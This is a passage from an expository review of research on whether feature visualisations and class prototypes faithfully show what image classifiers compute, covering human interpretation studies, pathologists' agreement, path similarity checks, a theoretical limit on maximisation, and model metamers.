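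The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs, compared with 50% for random guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 72% of the time with synthetic references and 91% with photographs when they again saw nine strong and nine weak examples. Participants who saw a single strong example did worse with both types, scoring about 65% with synthetic references and 73% with photographs. The single-example result matters for class prototypes because researchers often show only one per class.

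Neither a lack of training nor the choice of channels explains the gap. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who did not. People did only slightly better on channels that earlier researchers had picked as especially easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference was not significant.

Photographs had a built-in advantage because the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how networks respond to real images. That is reasonable for everyday use, but less so for finding trojans, where the important input may not resemble any available photograph. The test was also fairly easy, because the two photographs in each trial came from opposite extremes of activation and participants did not have to judge moderate ones.

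The main argument for synthetic images is that, unlike photographs, they show only what causes a response. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim. For each trial, they took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering about 16% of the picture. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more strongly.

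Because the two copies came from the same photograph, participants had to know which part of the scene mattered; recognising the right kind of scene was not enough. For example, a person who had learned from a synthetic image that the channel responds to a dog's eye should know that covering the eye lowers the activation more than covering the ear.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
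| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs | 67% |
| A mixture of the two | 67% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important part | 66% |
| None | 60% |

The paper's summary rounds the first figure to 68%. Each group had 50 participants, recruited online. The only significant differences were between the group without references and the other groups. Synthetic images helped people, but no more than photographs did, even though the task should have favoured synthetic images.

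Even the improvement over no images is small. Choosing the copy in which the square covers the less varied part of the photograph is right 63% of the time, without any knowledge of the channel. Choosing the copy that leaves the main object more visible is also right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 69% with synthetic images and 73% with photographs, so inattention probably does not explain the participants' low scores.

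Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated part of the earlier experiment online, and photographs again helped people more than synthetic images. The result therefore held outside the laboratory, but largely the same team ran both experiments, with the same network and the same method of making images.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to class prototypes. In the experiments on hidden units, participants knew nothing about a channel in advance, so even a rough impression of colour or texture could help. Someone looking at a class prototype knows the name of the class and already has a good idea of what its members look like, so the picture is useful only if it adds something, such as a face in the prototype for a gown.

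The results may also depend on how the images were made. Both experiments used the frequency search, whose class prototypes did not help people find trojans, while CPPN prototypes from the same network raised their success to 37%. Other methods might also do better in the tests with hidden channels. Whatever the method, such tests need a comparison group that sees no references. Without one, 67% would look like a clear success for synthetic images, when most of it came from what people could work out without them.

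### Pathologists reading tissue images

Only specialists can judge a prototype of a tissue type, so Gustav and colleagues asked four pathologists, one of them board-certified, to label real tissue scans, synthetic class images and the pictures in activation atlases. The classifier was a newly trained linear head on top of UNI, a large transformer that others had trained on tissue images. It distinguished nine types of tissue found in bowel cancer samples, such as fat, muscle and tumour, with 92% accuracy. Other versions distinguished between cancers from different organs.

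To make the class images, the researchers maximised each class's logit with a frequency search. Many of the results looked like their class. The images for fat, for example, had large empty bubbles with thin walls, and those for lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, had densely packed small nuclei. To measure how consistently the pathologists read the images, the researchers used Fleiss' κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

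$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the proportion of pairs of pathologists who gave an image the same label, averaged over all images. $P_e$ is the proportion expected if they had assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they did. It equals the sum of the squares of each label's share of all labels assigned. A κ of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

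Suppose all four pathologists label one image "muscle", all four label another "stroma" (the connective tissue around a tumour), and they split evenly between the two labels on a third. Four people form six pairs. All six pairs agree on each of the first two images, but only two pairs agree on the third, so $P = (1 + 1 + 1/3)/3 = 0.78$. Each label makes up half of the answers, so $P_e = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, and κ is 0.56.

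For the nine tissue types, κ was 0.75 on real scans but only 0.31 on class images. If the pathologists had used the nine labels equally often, a typical pair would have agreed on about 78% of the scans and 39% of the class images. Pathologists can agree on a wrong label, for example if they all mistake muscle for stroma, but when they often disagree, many of their labels must be wrong. If they rarely made the same mistake, 39% agreement would mean that each of them was right about 60% of the time, so the class images still carried a good deal of information.

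The pathologists agreed more on the tissue atlas, where κ was 0.58. The atlas pictures are based on averages rather than extremes, so they may look more like ordinary tissue. The comparison is not exact, because the atlas came from a middle layer of the network and its pictures did not represent the nine types equally.

On the cancer atlases, κ ranged from 0.82 for coarse groups to 0.11 for fine subclasses. The coarse labels treat all adenocarcinomas (cancers of gland-forming tissue) as a single class. Label fineness is not the only difference between the two figures, because the first comes from an atlas of five cancers and the second from an atlas of eleven.

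| Cancers in the atlas | κ with adenocarcinomas merged | κ with adenocarcinomas separate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 11 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

The range of cancers affected κ more than how finely they were labeled. Going from five cancers to eleven lowered κ by 0.45 when the adenocarcinomas were merged and by 0.48 when they were separate. Separating the adenocarcinomas lowered it by 0.23 for five cancers and 0.26 for eleven. An atlas of eight cancers fits this pattern, with a κ of 0.30 even when the adenocarcinomas were merged.

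Gustav and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity comes from the pathology, not from a flaw in the pictures. Classes that were hard to tell apart in the atlases were also hard to tell apart on real scans, and some of the confusions have an obvious biological cause. Stroma and smooth muscle, for instance, both stain pink and contain long, thin cells. The pathologists could also hardly separate colon from rectal adenocarcinomas. If two classes look alike, a faithful prototype of one should resemble the other.

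Ambiguity in the pathology explains which classes people confuse better than it explains how often they confuse them. The scans and the class images covered the same nine tissue types, and the same four pathologists labelled both, so the pathology was equally ambiguous in each. Yet κ fell from 0.75 on the scans to 0.31 on the class images. The network classified the nine types with 92% accuracy, so much of the information it used to tell them apart must have been missing from the class images or present in a form that the pathologists could not read.

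Some of the mistakes are also hard to explain by similarity between the diseases. The pathologists repeatedly labelled class images of a lymphoma as sarcoma, a cancer of connective tissue. Gustav and colleagues describe sheets of large round immune cells in the lymphoma images but bundles of elongated cells in the sarcoma images.

The occlusion experiment, which did not involve disease, shows signs of the same problem. Zimmermann and colleagues used Cohen's κ to measure how consistently pairs of participants made the same choices. It was 0.33 between participants who had seen photographs, 0.14 between those who had seen synthetic images, and 0.28 between those who had seen no references. The photograph and synthetic-image groups were equally accurate. Synthetic images may be harder to read consistently.

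The atlases provide some evidence for Gustav and colleagues' interpretation. Gustav and colleagues also labelled each atlas picture automatically with the class that its activations supported most. For the tissue types, these labels agreed with the pathologists' about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another. The pictures therefore seem to have conveyed much of the class information in their activations, at least in this easier task.

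To separate the two explanations, researchers could use feature inversion to recreate individual scans, each from its own features, and ask the pathologists to label both the original and the recreation. Each pair would show the same tissue, so any drop in agreement or accuracy would come from turning features into an image.

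## Whether networks process prototypes as they process real images

When people misread a prototype, the cause may be the picture or the viewer. Recording the network's activations does not depend on a viewer's interpretation. If a cat prototype shows what a network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as cat photographs do, in the middle of the network as well as at the end. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tests this using path similarity, which measures how alike two inputs' activations are at each layer.

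### The path similarity check

The check has four steps:

1. Make prototypes of a class by maximising its logit.
2. Run the prototypes and a set of photographs through the network, and record the activations at every layer.
3. At each layer, compute the rank correlation between the activations of two images. Do this for pairs of photographs from the same class, for pairs of photographs from different classes, and for pairs of one photograph and one prototype of its class.
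4. Average the results for each type of pair and put the prototypes on a scale where 0 is the average for different classes and 1 the average for the same class:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{proto} - \rho_{diff}}{\rho_{same} - \rho_{diff}}$$

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, compares the order of the units from most to least active. If there are $n$ units without ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between unit $i$'s ranks for the two images, then

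$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose a layer has five units. The table compares three images with a cat photograph whose activations are (8, 5, 3, 1, 0), which rank 1 to 5 in order.

| Image | Activations | Ranks | Sum of $d_i^2$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another cat photograph | 6, 7, 2, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Truck photograph | 3, 2, 9, 6, 0 | 3, 4, 1, 2, 5 | 16 | 0.2 |
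| Cat prototype | 20, 60, 0, 40, 10 | 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 | 14 | 0.3 |

The prototype's scaled similarity is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 0.17, so at this layer it resembles the cat photograph barely more than a truck does. Its activations are far larger than any photograph's, but this doesn't affect the result, because dividing them all by ten would leave their ranks unchanged.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the check to InceptionV1, in which they counted 138 layers and sub-layers. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten prototypes of each with the frequency search from *Feature Visualization*, and left out photographs the network misclassified. They compared only a sample of the image pairs, because comparing all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set would have taken about 1,800 years.

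In the first two thirds of the layers, the prototypes were about as similar to photographs of their own class as photographs of unrelated classes were, and the similarity rose only in the last third. Using cosine similarity or Pearson correlation instead led to the same conclusion. A difference only in the earliest layers would be acceptable, since a useful prototype could have unusual colours or edges, but the difference continued into the middle layers, which are supposed to respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

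Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar image would fail in the same way by recomputing the similarity of photograph pairs on two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which standard networks are about 10 to 15% less accurate, and NINCO contains only objects outside those classes. In both datasets, two photographs of the same class were much more alike than a prototype and an ImageNet photograph of its class, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore cannot explain the failure, although prototypes may differ from photographs far more than these datasets differ from ImageNet.

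Görgün and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the frequency search when they plotted feature vectors for five dog breeds in two dimensions. The photographs formed five separate clusters, but the prototypes of all five breeds fell on a single point away from every cluster.

Passing the check would not prove that a prototype is faithful either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, even though the cow is irrelevant to the unit.

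### The reply from Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow responded in 2023 to an earlier version of this criticism. They agreed that existing prototypes took unnatural paths through the network and presented Prototype Generation as a way to avoid this. For 11 random ImageNet classes, they averaged the activations of 100 photographs at each layer. They compared this class average with the activations of one prototype, the individual photographs, and 100 photographs from other classes. The table gives the mean rank correlation over all layers.

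| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On the scale from 0 to 1, these means put the prototypes at about 1.4 for ResNet-18 and 1.6 for InceptionV1, both above the level of real photographs.

The results for single layers are less uniform. Tagade and Rumbelow's definition requires a prototype to be closer to the class average than any individual photograph is at every layer. They report that, by rank correlation, the prototypes met this condition at 38 of 67 layers in ResNet-18 (57%) and 147 of 224 in InceptionV1 (66%). They also measured the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between activations and so, unlike rank correlation, depends on their size. By this measure, the prototypes were closer to the class average than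 the photographs were on average at 55 of 67 layers in ResNet-18 (82%) and 150 of 223 in InceptionV1 (67%). The L1 results make it unlikely that the prototypes achieved their good rank correlations with activations that were naturally ordered but wildly exaggerated.

Prototype Generation improves on the frequency search by this measure. In ResNet-18, its prototypes scored 0.61 for "mosquito net", 0.53 for "Alaskan malamute" and 0.54 for "flute", while those from the frequency search scored 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31. All three frequency-search scores are below 0.41, the average for photographs of entirely different classes.

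The comparison was uneven, however, because Tagade and Rumbelow tuned only their own method for path similarity. They chose its random transformations to maximise path similarity to real goldfish photographs, then used the same measure as evidence that the prototypes are natural. The problem is limited, since goldfish was not among the 11 test classes and the settings also worked on InceptionV1, for which they had not been tuned. But a fair comparison would require tuning the frequency search's transformations too.

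The tuning also qualifies the claim that the method needs no data. Checking whether a new classifier's prototypes follow natural paths would again require real images from each class, so someone who has only the network's weights has to assume that the settings carry over.

Another difficulty is that an average-like input can resemble an average more closely than any real example does. Suppose that a photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern common to its class and an equally strong pattern of its own, unrelated to those of other photographs. Averaging over many photographs cancels out the individual patterns, so the ordinary correlation between one photograph and the average is about 0.71. An input that produced only the common pattern would have a correlation of nearly 1, higher than any photograph's, even though the network would not be processing it like a photograph.

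Comparing prototypes with individual photographs, as Geirhos and colleagues did, does not remove this advantage. In the same example, two photographs correlate at 0.5, but a photograph and the common pattern correlate at 0.71. The same-class average, which defines 1 on the scale, is therefore not an upper limit. The failure of the frequency search is more striking as a result, since its images could have scored higher than photographs but scored much lower. A high score is also less informative, which weakens the evidence from Prototype Generation's success. Tagade and Rumbelow want a prototype to be more typical than any individual, so a score above 1 fits their definition, but it is evidence of typicality rather than natural processing.

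The advantage could even be unrelated to the class. An image made to be robust to large rotations and shifts may produce activity spread evenly over the frame, as the average of 100 differently composed photographs does. Comparing each class average with the prototypes of other classes as well as its own could test this. If a flute prototype matched the average malamute nearly as well as a malamute prototype did, much of the similarity would come from the method of making prototypes.

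The scale also magnifies small differences. In ResNet-18, the two reference values are 0.09 apart on average, and Tagade and Rumbelow's unscaled plots show them very close for most of the network and far apart only near the end. If they are 0.02 apart at some layer, a change of 0.02 in the prototype's correlation moves its score from 0 to 1. Geirhos and colleagues therefore dropped layers where the gap was below 0.01. One likely reason for the narrow gaps is that objects appear at different positions in different images. The largest layer of InceptionV1 has 802,816 activations, most of which repeat the same few features at different places in the image, so two photographs of the same cat can look unrelated at that layer if the cat has moved.

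### What a maximum can guarantee

Better methods might pass every empirical check, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a perfect search could reveal. They consider a function $f$, such as a class's probability, whose inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. The user receives the input $x_{max}$ where $f$ is highest, the input $x_{min}$ where it is lowest, and the values $f_{max}$ and $f_{min}$ at those inputs. The user then has to predict $f(x)$ for other inputs from this information.

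One prediction requires no picture. Guessing the midpoint between $f_{min}$ and $f_{max}$ for every input is never wrong by more than half the range. The central theorem is that, without strong knowledge about the function, no rule for interpreting the two inputs can guarantee anything better. Let $D$ be any such rule, and write $D(x)$ for its prediction. For every function $f$ there is another, $f'$, with the same highest and lowest inputs and values, for which

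$$\max_x |f'(x) - D(x)| \ge \frac{f_{max} - f_{min}}{2}$$

A pair of bird classifiers illustrates why. Let $b$ be the strength of a bird in the image and $r$ the strength of a branch, both between 0 and 1, and let the classifiers' scores for "bird" be

$$f_1 = 0.9b + 0.1r, \qquad f_2 = 0.1b + 0.9r$$

Both scores are lowest, at 0, when neither object is present, and highest, at 1, when both are at full strength. The two classifiers therefore have the same prototype, a bird on a branch. But for a branch without a bird, the first gives a score of 0.1 and the second 0.9. Anyone who has seen only the prototype has to make the same prediction for both. The prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, which is off by 0.4 for each classifier. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01 the error would be 0.49, and other pairs of functions raise it to 0.5, half the range of the scores.

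The proof uses the same reasoning for any two functions that share their extremes. At the input where they differ most, any single prediction must be wrong by at least half the difference for one of them. Geirhos and colleagues then construct pairs that differ as much as possible for each type of function. They also consider the easier task of predicting whether $f(x)$ is nearer to the maximum or the minimum. The table gives their results.

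| What the user knows about the function | Can the user predict its value? | Can the user predict which extreme is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It never falls, or never rises, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low enough |
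| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no rule works for all functions of that type, though some predictions may still be correct. For convex functions, the worst-case error is a quarter of the range instead of half. A linear function of one input is easy to predict because two points determine a straight line. A classifier with thousands of pixel inputs and no known limits on its shape is at the other end of the table, so maximising its output doesn't guarantee anything about how it treats other images.

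The theorem covers maximisation without a penalty, and adding one can sometimes reveal more about the function. Maximising $f_1 - \lambda(b^2 + r^2)$, with $\lambda$ large enough to keep both strengths below 1, produces an image with nine times as much bird as branch, while the same search on $f_2$ produces nine times as much branch as bird. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make linear functions predictable in this way. It works because a linear function, unlike a deep network, responds to each feature at the same rate everywhere.

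Tagade and Rumbelow object that ordinary evaluation has the same weakness, since two networks can agree on an entire test set and differ on the next input. This is true of any single future input, but a test on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs estimates accuracy on similar photographs with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, whatever the network's structure. A prototype has no comparable statistical guarantee, because the search selects it for its extreme score rather than at random. The theorem does not refute their recommendation to use prototypes alongside test scores, but the two are not equally reliable as evidence.

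The theorem also leaves open how often prototypes mislead in practice, because it covers the worst case and training might rarely produce functions that make prototypes misleading. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are very simple, so there is no obvious reason training would avoid them, but they treat the question as unsolved. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments predicted which photographs activated a unit better than chance. This is compatible with the theorem, which allows an observer's rule to work for some networks but gives no way to know in advance which ones.

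Some units may be more predictable than others. Geirhos and colleagues studied 84 units of InceptionV1, using earlier measurements of how well people could interpret each one. They took photographs that strongly activated each unit, optimised them further, and recorded how sharply the gradient changed direction. People understood units better when the gradient turned less over the first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship (0.02). These results only weakly support the idea that training networks to be more linear would make their prototypes more reliable.

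Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its accuracy barely changes. They therefore recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and showing real examples beside the visualisations.

### Whether other networks recognise prototypes

A prototype that only its own network can classify probably relies on quirks of that network. If networks with other designs assign it to the same class, it contains something they have all learned to use. Yin and colleagues generated images from a ResNet-50 and tested them on other ImageNet classifiers. Matching the stored activation statistics raised the share classified correctly from 27.6% to 92.7% for Inception-V3 and from 13.9% to 90.9% for MobileNet-V2.

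Transfer also depends on which network is inverted. *Plug-In Inversion* (2022) makes class images with a method that relies heavily on random transformations, and compares them with images from DeepDream, a search with simple penalties on size and roughness. When both methods inverted a vision transformer, every other network tested was more accurate on the Plug-In Inversion images. When they inverted ResMLP, a network without convolutions or attention, most networks were more accurate on the Plug-In Inversion images, but a few were so much more accurate on the DeepDream images that average accuracy was about equal for the two methods.

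CLIP provides a more demanding test because it was trained on captions instead of ImageNet labels. Görgün and colleagues used it to classify prototypes from several networks besides the ResNet-50. The table shows how often CLIP's prediction matched the intended class.

| Network that the prototypes came from | Frequency search | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
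| DenseNet-121 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 10.0% | 58.7% | 70.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | | 63.5% | 65.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | | 68.2% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L/32 | 10.3% | 17.5% | | 56.0% | 65.8% |

DeepInversion has no figures for the last three networks because they lack the batch-normalisation statistics it needs. DenseNet-121 classified all its DeepInversion images correctly, but CLIP recognised only a tenth of them. For ViT-L/16, CLIP recognised VITAL's images slightly more often than real photographs. VITAL relies on photographs of the class, so this result does not show that the transformer itself represents each class that clearly.

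People's judgements gave a similar result. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 participants to describe class images in their own words, then used a text encoder to score how close each description was in meaning to the true class name, with 1 for the same meaning. VITAL's median score was more than 0.2 higher than those of the other methods.

Networks can agree on a picture even when it does not look natural. *Shared Visual Abstractions* (2019) describes ink prints made by random search to raise the scores of six classifiers at once. Seven networks not used in the search also responded strongly to the prints, and one of them gave a "tick" print a higher score than every validation photograph of a tick. Networks trained on the same photographs can evidently respond strongly to the same few exaggerated shapes, much as two copies of AlexNet often gave the evolved patterns the same labels.

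### Images that match a photograph's activations

Prototypes may fail to transfer because maximisation pushes them to extremes. Model metamers, which avoid this problem, are inputs that look different from a real example but produce almost the same activations at a chosen layer. The term "metamer" comes from perception research, where it means physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people cannot tell apart.

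Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers of photographs by feature inversion, starting from noise and without a regulariser. They kept a metamer only if its features matched the photograph's far better than the features of random pairs of images match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph. People then sorted the images into 16 categories, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

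People recognised metamers from early layers, which closely resemble the original photographs. Their accuracy fell almost to chance on metamers from the deepest layers of standard networks, and their errors showed no consistent pattern. This happened with ten networks, five of them trained on especially large datasets. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did speech-recognition networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

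These results limit what path similarity can show. Once an image matches a photograph at one layer, it matches at every later layer, because the rest of the network receives the same input. A metamer of a late layer therefore passes any check from that layer onward, even if it looks like noise. Its activations at earlier layers can differ, and usually do. The frequency-search prototypes had a similar profile, with little similarity for most of the network and more near the end, so their late-layer scores are weak evidence that they contain anything a person would recognise.

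Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks. Most failed to recognise the late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from many vision networks, how often people recognised the metamers correlated strongly with how often other networks did. The networks therefore seem to be insensitive to certain differences between images that both people and other networks detect. An optimiser can freely change an image in these ways, and the result looks like noise to people and is unrecognisable to other networks.

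Given the correlation, showing a new kind of prototype to several unrelated networks could be an easy first test before recruiting people. The test would be less reliable for images optimised against many networks at once, such as the ink prints, because the optimisation already favours images on which networks agree.

Adversarial training made late-layer metamers easier to recognise for both people and other networks, though people still did worse on them than on photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that resisted attacks better did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31), so robustness itself does not seem to be the cause. A smoothness penalty during the search also helped, but less than adversarial training. Feather and colleagues left such penalties out of their main experiments because they can hide how far the network's responses differ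 from human perception.

An unrecognisable metamer shows that a network responds to some strange images as it does to a photograph, but other images that produce the same response may look normal. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search to find images that leave a network's response nearly unchanged. For the late layers of standard networks, these images were further from the original photograph than metamers were, yet other networks recognised them far more often. A prototype's strange appearance can therefore depend on which of many equivalent inputs the search finds.

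Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to remove each network's quirks by optimising one image for several networks in turn, switching networks every ten steps for 40,000 steps in all. Late-layer metamers of a single network remained unrecognisable, as in the earlier study, but an ensemble of four convolutional networks produced natural-looking images that other networks could recognise. An ensemble of standard transformers produced images that were neither natural nor recognisable. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks often misclassified them.

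Optimising for several networks would presumably make class prototypes easier to recognise too, but the prototypes would then reveal less about any single network. If one bird classifier relies on branches and three others do not, a prototype optimised for all four may contain no branch, and the first classifier's fault would go unnoticed.
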